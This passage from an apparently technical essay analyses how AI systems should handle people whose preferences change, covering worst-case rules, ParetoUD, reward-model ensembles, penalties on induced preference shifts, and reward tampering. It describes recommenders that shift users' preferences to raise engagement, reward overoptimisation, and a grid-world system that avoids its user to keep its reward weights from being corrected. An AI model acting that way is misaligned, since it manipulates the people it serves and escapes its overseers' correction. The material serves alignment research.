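| Change to Bob's case | Maximin | Minimax regret | Maximin after rescaling | Maximin gain over inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| Influenced Bob rates everything 100 points lower | 68% | 65% | 50% | 0% |
| Influenced Bob multiplies all his ratings by ten | 48% | 95% | 50% | 0% |
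| The system gets a third action, which unaffected Bob rates at −1,000 and influenced Bob at −100 | 35% | 65% | 90% | 0% |
| A third candidate joins, who gives 10 to inaction and −500 to the content | 15% | 28% | 50% | 0% |
| Influenced Bob leaves the list | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Maximin favours whoever rates everything low. Minimax regret doesn't change when a constant is added to one reward function, because it compares scores only within each function, but it favours whoever uses the widest range. Rescaling removes both effects but makes the result depend on actions nobody wants. Neither Bob would want the third action, yet it stretches unaffected Bob's scale so far that his dislike of conspiracy content looks minor, and the share rises from 50% to 90%. Rescaling also assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to every candidate, including one who barely cares what the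 system does.

The last column never changes, but only because the baseline suits unaffected Bob. Suppose the designer's baseline were a feed that already showed conspiracy content at every step. If the share were reduced to $p$, unaffected Bob would gain $1100(1-p)$ points and influenced Bob would lose $2000(1-p)$, so the same rule would keep the content at every step. The baseline, the scale and the list of candidates therefore decide the result, and a designer has to settle all three before using a worst-case rule.

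### Where the rules come from, and how to compute them

Researchers developed maximin and minimax regret for a different problem, before the worry about changing preferences arose. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) considers a system whose user has one fixed reward function that the designer knows only roughly. The user's behaviour, answers to questions or expert advice rule out some reward functions, and a set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the rest. The system has to act sensibly before anyone knows which function in $\mathcal{R}$ is the right one.

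*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) favours minimax regret over maximin because maximin plans for the worst reward function in the set, which makes it conservative. Suppose every policy scores between −1,000 and −999 under one reward function and higher under all the others. Maximin then chooses the policy that scores best under that one function, gaining at most one point, and ignores the others. Minimax regret penalises a policy by how far it falls short of the best policy under the same reward function, so the penalty under this one is at most one point. The paper also mentions a percentile criterion, which can be less pessimistic than maximin but requires prior information about which reward functions are likely.

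To compute regret, Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. If $f$ is that list of frequencies and $r$ the matching list of rewards, the policy's value is the product $r \cdot f$. In Bob's case, without discounting, $f$ has just two entries, $10(1-p)$ and $10p$. Minimax regret becomes

$$\min_f\ \max_g\ \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\ (r \cdot g - r \cdot f)$$

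One can read this as a game in which the designer picks the policy $f$, and then an opponent picks the reward function $r$ and the rival policy $g$ that make $f$ look as bad as possible.

Solving the game exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast on every large problem. Regan and Boutilier's shortcut is that the opponent only ever needs nondominated policies, meaning policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. (Bob's case has two: always show the content and never show it.) Their fastest method then works as follows:

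1. Start with a short list of moves for the opponent, each consisting of a reward function and the best policy for it.
2. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against the moves on the list.
3. For every nondominated policy, find the reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ that gives it the greatest advantage over the policy from step 2.
4. If the greatest of these advantages is larger than the regret from step 2, add that move to the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop, because the opponent has no better move.

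A second algorithm finds the nondominated policies. It takes a policy it already has, changes one action in one state, and searches for a reward function under which the altered policy beats every policy found so far. If it finds one, it adds the best policy for that reward function. It repeats this until no such change yields a policy that beats the others under any candidate reward function.

Regan and Boutilier tested the first method on small random problems with three to seven states and five actions, where it took roughly a tenth of the time of their earlier one. What limits the approach is the number of nondominated policies. Adding states made little difference, with the average rising from about 3 to 11 as the number of states went from 4 to 64. Adding independent numbers to the description of the reward function made a huge difference. These are the averages for problems with 64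 states:

| Numbers describing the reward function | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Far fewer policies were often enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward numbers, 500 well-chosen policies gave the minimax regret to within 2%. Finding those policies took under two hours, and calculating the regret then took less than half a second. In a later paper, *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier warn that the full set is generally too large to be useful, and they add and remove policies while the user is still answering questions. The times are for computers from 2010, but the main obstacle to representing a person's possible cognitive states is the growth in the number of policies, since those states would take many more than eight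 numbers to represent.

Bob's case differs more deeply from this older work, where the user has one reward function and the list of candidates is long only because the designer doesn't know which is correct. Each answer from the user shortens the list, and minimax regret can be used to work out how much the next answer could help. Bob's two reward functions are known exactly, and asking him more questions won't remove either, since each is correct about what he wants in one of his states. Hedging between them is a moral compromise between two people he could be. The original argument for worst-case rules, that one should be careful when one doesn't know, doesn't support that compromise.

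### Requiring every self to do at least as well as without the system

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every candidate rates it at least as high as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in C$$

Inaction always satisfies UD, so UD alone doesn't make a system useful. The paper's eighth objective, ParetoUD, requires a UD policy that is also Pareto efficient, meaning that no other UD policy raises one candidate's score without lowering another's. If some policy scores higher than inaction under every candidate, the system has to follow that policy or a comparable one.

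They note that each of the other seven objectives can select a policy that some self rates as worse than inaction. That self would rather nobody had built the system.

Taylor's case shows that ParetoUD can permit an AI system to influence a person. Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the system can persuade Taylor into either career or do nothing, which leaves Taylor undecided. The undecided Taylor would be equally happy with either career, while a Taylor who has become a cook thinks cooking was the best choice, and one who has become a teacher thinks teaching was. No single policy is best for all three selves, but all three agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Each kind of persuasion is therefore better than inaction for every self, which makes both UD, so ParetoUD rules out leaving Taylor alone.

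It doesn't choose the career, though. Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily and suggest that later work could share the gains over inaction fairly among the selves. The gap is larger than it may look, since the system ends up choosing someone's profession by a method that has nothing to do with that person. But filling it brings the problem of scale back. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every self gives 0 to staying stuck and the selves rate the careers like this:

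| | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 10 | 10 |
| Taylor the cook | 10 | 4 |
| Taylor the teacher | 3 | 10 |

If the system has to pick one career, maximin gain picks teaching, because its smallest gain is 4 and cooking's is 3. If Taylor the teacher doubled all their ratings, the smallest gain from cooking would rise to 6 and the rule would pick cooking, although nobody's preferences had changed. ParetoUD accepts both careers before and after the doubling. Its main advantage over the other worst-case rules is that it never compares one self's points with another's.

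Agreement like Taylor's is rare in the paper's cases. ParetoUD selects inaction for Bob, Derek, Diana and the clickbait reader, because one self's objection is enough to rule out an action. The knee-surgery patient, for instance, would get no exercise reminders because he objects to them while he is stiff. Carroll and colleagues accept that this is often too conservative. They add that if a system can't do anything that every self would welcome, that may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build it.

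ParetoUD acts in only one other case, Charlie's, and the result is troubling. Like initial reward, it raises his water target to three units. All his possible selves prefer what he then drinks, because each aims for at least two units. But the worry still lowers his own rating of his situation by 4 points.

The test misses this drop because it compares scores only within one reward function. Worried Charlie suffers from his worry, but he judges both the system's behaviour and inaction while worried, so the worry lowers both scores and cancels out. Carroll and colleagues say that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any self by construction. That holds for harm as each self measures it, but not for the harm Charlie suffers, which is being turned into a self who is worse off. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a policy that usually helps and occasionally goes very badly can pass.

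### Who belongs on the list?

Carroll and colleagues put every reachable reward function on the list, so the list depends on what the system can do, even though including them all sounds neutral. Influenced Bob's reward function is a candidate because the system can influence Bob into having it. If the system also learned to turn Bob into a gambler, the gambler's reward function would be added, and maximin would have to take it into account too.

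Under UD, such selves can't force the system to act, because every candidate's gain from inaction is zero. Influenced Bob can't demand conspiracy theories, but he can still block other actions. Suppose the system could also remind Bob about medical appointments, which he welcomes now, and that reading conspiracy theories would make him distrust doctors. The distrustful Bob may never exist, since the system has no need to create him, but he would rate the reminders below inaction, so UD forbids them. A more persuasive system could create more Bobs with objections, so UD allows it to do less. That may be a reasonable precaution with a system nobody trusts, but it is an odd reason to withhold reminders that Bob welcomes.

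Leaving out selves that only manipulation could produce fixes Bob's case, since every rule then selects inaction. But the designer has to decide which changes count as manipulation, and can't tell from the structure of the model, because Bob's and Diana's cases have the same structure. Excluding every self that the system influenced would be too broad. It would remove the unhappy poet Derek becomes, who is the only candidate with any experience of that life and the only one who objects to encouraging Derek.

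One could also list only the selves who actually occur. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, do something similar when they score how well a system serves a group. They check on everyone at intervals and treat each person at each check as a separate individual. They then use Nash welfare, which multiplies the scores together, instead of taking the minimum.

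Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for friends with different tastes. Suppose there are two friends and twenty dinners, and each friend's score, checked after the tenth and twentieth dinners, is the number of dinners so far at that friend's favourite kind of place. If the first ten dinners suit one friend and the last ten suit the other, the scores are 10 and 0 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, so the product of all four scores is 0. Alternating gives 5 and 5, then 10 and 10, for a product of 2,500. The rule therefore favours taking turns over making one friend wait.

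The friends' tastes stay fixed in this example. Where a system can change what people want, listing only the selves who occur lets the system influence who evaluates it, which was also the problem with real-time reward. Klassen and colleagues recognise a version of this danger, noting that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy, which could give a system an incentive to manipulate people. Multiplying ratings can also rank options wrongly when some ratings are negative. If the system showed Bob conspiracy content 30% of the time, his two selves would give totals of −230 and −400, whose product is a large positive number. That option would rank above inaction, which has a negative product even though unaffected Bob, at least, likes it.

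The list could also include selves the person will never become, such as a perfectly informed and calm version of them. Carroll and colleagues point out that adding such a self makes the UD part of ParetoUD harder to satisfy, because one more self can object, and the Pareto efficiency part easier to satisfy, because a rival policy must be at least as good for that self too before it can displace the current one.

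An ideal self could help Taylor. If a fully informed Taylor knew that teaching would exhaust them and rated it below staying stuck, only cooking would pass the test. But no reward-learning method can collect ratings from a person who doesn't exist, so the designer would have to supply them and could settle almost any case by deciding what the ideal self thinks.

### Experiments with worst-case training

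Researchers have trained language models with worst-case scoring, but the candidate reward functions differed by model error or by person rather than over time. The experiments show how such training behaves, but not whether it handles changing preferences well.

In one line of work, the candidates are several attempts to learn the same reward function, and the aim is to reduce overoptimisation. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, so training against it first improves a system's answers and then makes them worse, as the system finds answers that the model overrates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether several such models are harder to exploit than one.

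Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. It compared pairs of answers to about 46,000 prompts, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its choices to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same data. These differed only in their random seeds, which set part of their starting values and the order of the data. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters produced the answers.

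Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, and by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. If $R_i(q,a)$ is the score that model $i$ gives to answer $a$ to question $q$, the last two are

$$\min_i R_i(q,a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{5}\sum_i R_i(q,a) - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\big[R_i(q,a)\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The lowest score gives protection as long as at least one of the five doesn't overrate the answer. The mean gives less, because one model's mistake can pull it up.

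The experiment used the scores in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes many answers, here up to 12,500, and the system returns the one with the highest score. As judged by the gold model, the ensembles ended up about 75% better than a single reward model when the data contained flipped verdicts, and about 30% better when it didn't. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement prevented overoptimisation, but taking the mean didn't when the data contained flipped verdicts.

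The other method, PPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the language model itself. With PPO, worst-case scoring reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Eliminating it also required penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour. With the ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough and didn't noticeably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the answers noticeably worse.

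This is good evidence that worst-case scoring helps against random errors in a reward model, at least at this small scale and with a model in place of the human. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports initial experiments with an ensemble whose candidates share most of one network and differ only in their final layers. It worked as well as a full ensemble and needed less time and memory.

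Using the lowest score does not protect people from a system's influence. If a chatbot had already flattered everyone whose verdicts trained the five reward models, all five would learn to reward flattery, and a flattering answer's lowest score would still be high.

A designer also can't simply replace Bob's selves with the five models. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each answer separately, whereas maximin as defined above takes the lowest total. Applied to Bob step by step, their rule gives −100 to both doing nothing (influenced Bob's rating) and showing conspiracy content (unaffected Bob's rating), so the two options tie. The disagreement penalty breaks the tie, but which option wins depends on the units. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which worked best in their best-of-n runs, doing nothing wins on Bob's original ratings. If the designer divides every rating by 100, showing the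 content wins, because the variance shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the mean only by a factor of 100.

In the other line of work, the candidates are groups of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from a proof that training with a single reward function can't align a model with diverse preferences. Learning a separate reward function for each group doesn't solve this on its own, since everyone still has to share one model. The paper's answer comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which holds that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. The training objective is

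$$\max_\pi\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward that group $u$ gives to the model's answers, and the second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes moving away from a reference model.

The egalitarian argument is much stronger for groups than for one person's reachable selves. A minority whose wishes a chatbot ignores exists whatever the chatbot does, and it is harmed, but Influenced Bob is not harmed if the system never creates him. The formula still works for reachable selves, but the reason for caring about the minimum, that somebody has to live with it, doesn't apply to selves who never exist.

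*MPO* (2025), a later paper on mixing diverse preferences, connects max-min training with the more common method of maximising a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, and finds notable practical limitations in both. The max-min objective is a weighted sum with the least favourable weights. For Bob, those weights are 20/31 for his unaffected self and 11/31 for his influenced self. With these weights, every share of conspiracy content has a weighted total of −290, which is also the best score that maximin can reach. Maximin therefore gives influenced Bob about a third of the weight, although nobody has decided that he should have that much.

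## Does combining a person's initial preferences with their natural changes avoid both failures?

A designer can set the weights directly instead of accepting the ones a worst-case rule implies. Initial reward and natural-shifts reward look like a good pair to combine. Neither gives the system credit for changing the evaluator. Natural-shifts reward accounts for changes of mind that people reach for their own reasons, which initial reward misses. And if someone would have changed for the worse, initial reward still counts what they wanted before.

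Let $J_{\text{init}}(\pi)$, $J_{\text{nat}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{RT}}(\pi)$ be the average totals that a policy earns under initial, natural-shifts and real-time reward. The simplest hybrid is a weighted sum, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 on initial reward:

$$\max_\pi\ \lambda J_{\text{init}}(\pi) + (1-\lambda) J_{\text{nat}}(\pi)$$

A designer could also start from real-time reward and subtract a penalty for departing from a reference, such as the person's natural changes:

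$$\max_\pi\ J_{\text{RT}}(\pi) - \nu D(\pi)$$

Here $D$ measures the departure and $\nu$ sets how heavily it is penalized. The strictest version is a hard constraint, as in constrained real-time reward, which rules out every policy that departs from the reference. With only a penalty, influencing someone can still be the best policy if it gains enough reward to outweigh the penalty.

### Choosing a weight for Bob

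Suppose Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when he starts using the system, but would lose interest after one step if the system did nothing. The calculations for Bob below use his ratings from Carroll and colleagues but don't appear in their paper.

At the first step, both parts of the weighted sum use influenced Bob's ratings, so the system shows him the content whatever the weight. From the second step on, initial reward still uses influenced Bob, but natural-shifts reward uses the unaffected Bob he would have become. The combined scores for each step are:

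- Showing the content: $100\lambda - 100(1-\lambda) = 200\lambda - 100$
- Doing nothing: $-100\lambda + 10(1-\lambda) = 10 - 110\lambda$

Showing the content scores higher when $\lambda$ is greater than 11/31, or about 0.355. Above that threshold, the system keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist permanently, although he would have recovered on his own. The threshold is well below one half because influenced Bob's ratings of the two actions are 200 points apart, while unaffected Bob's are only 110 apart. If influenced Bob multiplied his ratings by ten, the threshold would drop to about 0.05.

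Recovery is usually slower than this. Suppose that Bob, left alone, has a 10% chance of recovering at each step and never relapses. Natural-shifts reward then moves its weight gradually from influenced Bob to unaffected Bob, and $\lambda$ determines how long the system goes on showing him the content:

| Weight on initial reward | Steps with conspiracy content |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 25 |
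| 0.35 | 47 |
| 0.36 | All of them |

A small weight on initial reward therefore delays the response to Bob's change of mind, and a slightly larger one prevents it altogether.

This seems to favour a low weight, but the opposite case requires a high one. Suppose Bob starts out unaffected, and his friends will convince him of the theories after the first step whatever the system does. Natural-shifts reward then switches to influenced Bob's preferences, while initial reward keeps using unaffected Bob's. The weight $\lambda$ has to be at least 20/31, or about 0.645, to keep the system from showing him the content.

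| Design | Bob would recover if left alone | Bob's friends would convince him |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.25$ | Shows the content once, then stops | Shows it from the second step on |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.5$ | Always shows it | Shows it from the second step on |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda = 0.75$ | Always shows it | Never shows it |
| Hard constraint | Never shows it | Shows it from the second step on |

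No choice of weight keeps the content away from Bob in both cases after the first step, and an even split fails in both. The hard constraint works well for the recovering Bob, but not for the Bob with persuasive friends. He will believe the theories whether or not the system shows them to him, so showing them doesn't count as influence, and real-time reward then favours showing them.

The parameter $\lambda$ weighs Bob's earlier selves against his later ones, but we judged the two cases by which Bob has the better reasons. One could object that the second case isn't a failure, because Bob's friends persuaded him, as friends do, and a system that ignored his new interests would be holding him to outdated wishes. That objection is reasonable for most interests, and would be plainly right if his friends had got him into jazz.

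### Failures that both parts share

Where initial reward and natural-shifts reward favour the same bad policy, no weight can help. Suppose that $\pi^*$ is optimal under both. Then for any other policy $\pi$ and any $\lambda$,

$$\lambda J_{\text{init}}(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J_{\text{nat}}(\pi^*) \ \geq\ \lambda J_{\text{init}}(\pi) + (1-\lambda) J_{\text{nat}}(\pi)$$

because each term on the left is at least as large as the matching term on the right. If $\lambda$ is strictly between 0 and 1, any policy that falls short under either part also falls short under the sum, so a careful choice among tied policies doesn't help either. This short proof isn't from the literature on changing preferences, but it needs nothing beyond the definitions.

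Initial reward and natural-shifts reward both favour encouraging Derek, the poet, and showing clickbait to the reader, so every mixture of the two does too.

Combining the two keeps the main advantage of both, which is that the system gains nothing merely by changing the evaluator. The system can still influence the evaluator as a side effect of pursuing other things, but some researchers expect this influence to be milder than influence that an objective rewards directly. According to Carroll and colleagues, the researchers who formalized this expectation call a setting "stable" if it holds there, and their own simulated recommender was not stable.

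To avoid the failure in Derek's case, the designer has to add an evaluation that gives a different result from the other two. Real-time reward is an obvious candidate because it counts the unhappy poet's own ratings.

### Penalising departures from a reference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this combination in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), two years before the paper that introduced DR-MDPs. They started from real-time engagement and penalised departures from two references, the user's initial preferences and their natural preference shifts. They regard both as "safe", meaning that a system that stays close to them probably won't do anything terrible.

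Their measure of departure compares evaluations of the same content. Let $r_t$ be the score that the user gives to an item at step $t$, $r_t^{\text{init}}$ the score that their initial self would give it, and $r_t^{\text{nat}}$ the score under their natural preferences. The departures are the differences $r_t - r_t^{\text{init}}$ and $r_t - r_t^{\text{nat}}$, summed over the steps and averaged. With prices $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the objective for each step is

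$$r_t - \nu_1\big(r_t - r_t^{\text{init}}\big) - \nu_2\big(r_t - r_t^{\text{nat}}\big) = (1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\, r_t + \nu_1 r_t^{\text{init}} + \nu_2 r_t^{\text{nat}}$$

The penalised objective is therefore a weighted sum of real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward. The experiments weighted the three equally, which corresponds to penalty coefficients of one third each. If the coefficients add up to 1, real-time reward drops out, leaving only initial and natural-shifts reward. If they add up to more than 1, the weight on real-time reward becomes negative, and the system is rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

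In the original case, Bob starts out unaffected and would stay that way, so both references are unaffected Bob and only the total penalty weight $\nu = \nu_1 + \nu_2$ matters. Once Bob is influenced, showing him the content gives a reward of $100 - 200\nu$ per step, compared with 10 for leaving him alone from the start. Over a long enough horizon, influencing him is the better policy whenever $\nu$ is below 0.45. Equal weights prevent this because they put $\nu$ at two thirds. But the more the system can make a person value the content, the larger $\nu$ has to be. If influenced Bob gave the content 1,000 points, $\nu$ would have to be at least 0.9, and equal weights would fail.

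Adding real-time reward also makes the recovering Bob's case worse. With equal weights, his current self and his initial self both favour the content, so the system never lets him recover.

Derek's case shows a problem with the measure, which can be negative and so isn't a distance in the usual sense. In a made-up example, ambitious Derek gives the poet's life 10 points per step, the unhappy poet gives it −10, and both give 0 to inaction. The difference is −20, so subtracting the penalty adds points, and the system earns a bonus for turning Derek into someone who hates what he once wanted. With equal weights, the poet's life scores about 3.3 per step, so the system still does best by encouraging him. Still, this approach has one advantage over the two-part mixture. If the unhappy poet's rating fell to −30, the total would be negative and the system would leave Derek alone, whereas the mixture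 would keep encouraging him however miserable he became.

Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs. For example, counting only positive differences would remove the bonus, but the objective would then no longer reduce to a simple weighted sum.

### An experiment with simulated users

The harder practical problem is finding out what someone's natural preferences would have been. Nobody observes a person's preferences, and even a complete record of clicks comes from the feed they actually saw. Carroll and colleagues estimate the preferences in four stages:

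1. Collect histories of the slates that earlier recommenders showed (a slate is the set of items on offer at one time) and the items that users picked.
2. Train a neural network to turn a history into a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. Since there are no recorded preferences to train on, the designer assumes a rule for how preferences produce choices and trains the network until the implied choices match the real ones.
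3. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, let it pick a slate, draw a simulated choice from the network, add both to the history, and repeat. The average over many such runs is the forecast.
4. To estimate natural shifts for someone who already uses the system, use a second network to infer their starting preferences from their later behaviour. A third network then predicts how those preferences would have developed with random slates.

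The random slates stand in for the system's absence. In the assumed choice model, people pick an item more often when the slate contains more of it and when it fits their preferences better. Fit enters the model exponentially.

The researchers simulated users so that they could check the estimates against known preferences. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, initially around 130 degrees. Users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to like. They expect future slates to look like the most common items in the current one. The researchers made users' choices less random when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees. Predictable users are easier to engage, so a recommender can increase engagement by moving users' preferences towards those angles.

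The network trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. On new histories, it estimated preferences almost as well as a calculation based on exactly how the users change. It did similarly well when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. Errors in the rule also made predictions of choices worse, which a company could check with real data.

The researchers then trained recommenders with and without the penalty, using either a one-step (myopic) or a long horizon. In a first round, they used the users' true dynamics instead of the estimates. The table shows the average total score per user.

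| Content judged by | Myopic, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Myopic, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving nearly everyone's preferences to one spot. Users would have got nothing out of the content it showed them under their initial preferences, and would have disliked it under the preferences they would have developed naturally. The myopic recommender pushed people's preferences in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender left people's preferences much closer to where they started and to where random slates would have taken them.

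These results support the method less than the bottom row suggests. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the sum, so their high scores on it mainly show that the training worked. The plots of how preferences moved, which the researchers judged by eye, are better evidence. Engagement also fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this slight, but few companies that depend on engagement would accept it voluntarily.

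The last column also includes a negative departure, for the penalised recommender. On average, its content scored higher by users' initial preferences (6.21) than by their current ones (5.28), which is a mild form of staleness.

In a second round, the researchers used only what a company could have. They trained the long-horizon recommenders on simulated choices from the learned network and scored them with estimated preferences. The ranking stayed the same, and by the true dynamics the penalised recommender scored 15.52 in total and the unpenalised one 3.36. But the estimates were least accurate for the unpenalised recommender, putting its total at 7.17, more than twice its real score. Most of that error came from the natural preferences, by which its content really scored −1.83 but was estimated to score +1.48. A company relying on the estimate would have wrongly concluded that the content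 suited people's natural preferences.

The simulation doesn't show how often real recommenders behave like this, because the researchers designed it so that a long-horizon system would gain from shifting preferences. Real people also change for reasons the simulation leaves out, such as learning about the world, and Carroll and colleagues expect that capturing this could take much more data, with greater variety. The simulated users must pick something from every slate and can't close the app. The method also treats a preference as whatever explains the next choice, so it can't represent someone who clicks on gossip every evening but wishes they didn't.

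### What would have happened naturally?

Better estimation wouldn't settle what "natural" should mean. In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues describe the ideal version as the way a person's preferences would develop if they could see and absorb all existing content and choose freely. Nobody can collect data from such a person, so the random recommender is a substitute. It removes the recommender's own choices, but it still influences people. In the simulation, random slates moved people towards the opposite spot from the one the trained recommenders favoured.

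A random feed also depends on what there is to sample. If nine in ten uploads to a video site are celebrity gossip, nine tenths of its random feed will be too, and a user's "natural" preferences will drift towards gossip. Video makers may have chosen gossip because last year's algorithm promoted it. Other default feeds have similar problems. Carroll and colleagues admit that treating an upvote-ranked feed as inaction, as in their 2024 clickbait example, is somewhat arbitrary.

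Natural changes are even harder to identify when several systems influence the same person. Suppose Bob uses two video apps that both show him conspiracy theories, and either one would be enough to convince him. If one app had done nothing, the other would have convinced him anyway, so neither app counts as influencing Bob when compared with its own inaction. Under natural-shifts reward, his new beliefs then count as a natural change, and both apps keep feeding them. A regulator could avoid this by defining inaction as all the apps doing nothing at once, but no single company could estimate the effect of that from its own data.

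The starting date also matters, because a forecast that begins with today's preferences includes whatever earlier systems did to them. The 2022 method tries to avoid this by reconstructing what people wanted before they first used the platform, but it can recover only their early preferences, not the other facts about them that affect how they change. Even with perfect data, the reconstruction becomes less relevant over time. After ten years with an AI assistant, Alice may have a different job, different friends and a different diet than she would have had without one. It is hard to see why the tastes she would have had without the assistant should decide what she eats now.

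Some natural changes are also bad for the person. Someone sinking into depression may stop wanting to see their friends. Natural-shifts reward would gradually stop valuing reminders to call them, and a hard constraint would forbid the system from doing anything that slowed the decline. A weight on initial reward would help here, but it would also hold back a teenager who is outgrowing an old interest.

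Carroll and colleagues recommend that designers be more careful about influence in areas where it is harder to say what inaction means. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify a value for $\lambda$ or $\nu$.

### Weights from philosophy

People also face this choice in their own lives, and philosophers have looked for a principled way to set the weights. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew asks which values someone should use for a decision when their values have changed or will change, for instance on becoming a parent or moving abroad. He answers that people should think of themselves as a group of selves with different values, and decide as a group would.

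Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out how this works. Each past, present and future self $i$ gives a possible outcome $o$ a value $u_i(o)$. The value for the whole person is the weighted sum

$$\sum_i w_i\, u_i(o), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

and the person picks the option with the highest expected value, using their current beliefs about what is likely. This is the same kind of formula as the hybrids above, and it needs the same common scale for different selves, a problem that Pettigrew discusses at length.

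Rationality alone puts almost no limits on the weights, so Pettigrew adds considerations that make some weights more reasonable than others. The main one is psychological connectedness, which he takes from Parfit. A self that shares more of one's present memories and values gets more weight, which keeps people from dropping their values as soon as others would be easier to satisfy. Past selves also deserve some weight if one now justly benefits from their sacrifices. If Alice is healthy today because an earlier Alice put up with months of salad, the earlier Alice's instruction about fast food still deserves some weight.

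Burri objects that this gives less guidance than it seems to. She starts from one of Pettigrew's examples, in which Fernando can join a pension scheme that will give 10% of his pension to effective charities, but can't back out later. He wants to join now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should act on his current values, and connectedness supports this, since Fernando is closer to his current self than to his retired self.

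Burri then imagines Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction, so that she wants the portraits now and will prefer the charities later. By the same reasoning she should commit the money to portraits, but Burri finds it at least as reasonable to say that her later values are morally better and deserve more weight. Pettigrew's theory can allow for that, because he doesn't claim that his list of considerations is complete. But then the weights depend on a judgement about which values are better, and the formula doesn't supply that judgement. Burri still recommends the book, arguing that no work in decision theory can do much better.

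The objection is serious for a designer because the two Bob cases above have the same structure as those of Fernando and Fernanda. Connectedness protects the Bob who starts out unaffected and has persuasive friends. But if Bob is already influenced when he first opens the app, connectedness gives most of the weight to his influenced self, and any weight above 11/31 is enough to keep him influenced.

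A system that uses these weights on someone's behalf must also decide when to calculate them, which Pettigrew's decision-maker doesn't have to do. If the designer fixes them from the person's first day, they behave much like initial reward. If the system recalculates them at every step, the most weight always goes to the current self, which the system can influence. It could then gradually lead Bob to believe the conspiracy theories, with each new Bob closely connected to the one before.

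## Does it help to update the reward function regularly, or to ask for feedback later?

A designer could keep measuring what the person wants instead of fixing weights in advance, or could wait to ask for feedback until the person has seen how the system's advice turned out. Regular updates keep evaluations from getting very old. Whether they also prevent manipulation and lock-in depends partly on how the system plans for future updates.

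### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study systems that can affect their own reward function, for example by editing its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. One remedy they analyse, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is current-reward-function optimization. At each step, the system predicts how the future would go under different plans and scores those futures with the reward function it has now. It takes the first action of the best plan, then repeats the process with whatever reward function it has by then. In DR-MDP notation, the system at step $k$ maximises

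$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=k}^{k+H-1} r_t(\theta_k)\right]$$

Unlike in real-time reward, every future step gets its score from $\theta_k$, which no action at step $k$ can alter.

Their example is a small grid where a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants only diamonds there. At each step the reward is

$$R_t = w_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal}) + w_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal})$$

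where each weight is 1 or −1. The weights start out wrong, so the system earns points for rocks instead of diamonds. Passing the user's tile corrects both weights, and stepping on either of two other tiles flips one weight. The results depend on how the system plans:

| How the system plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Scores each future step with the weights it will have then | Sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
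| Scores the future with its current weights, and foresees that an update would change its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
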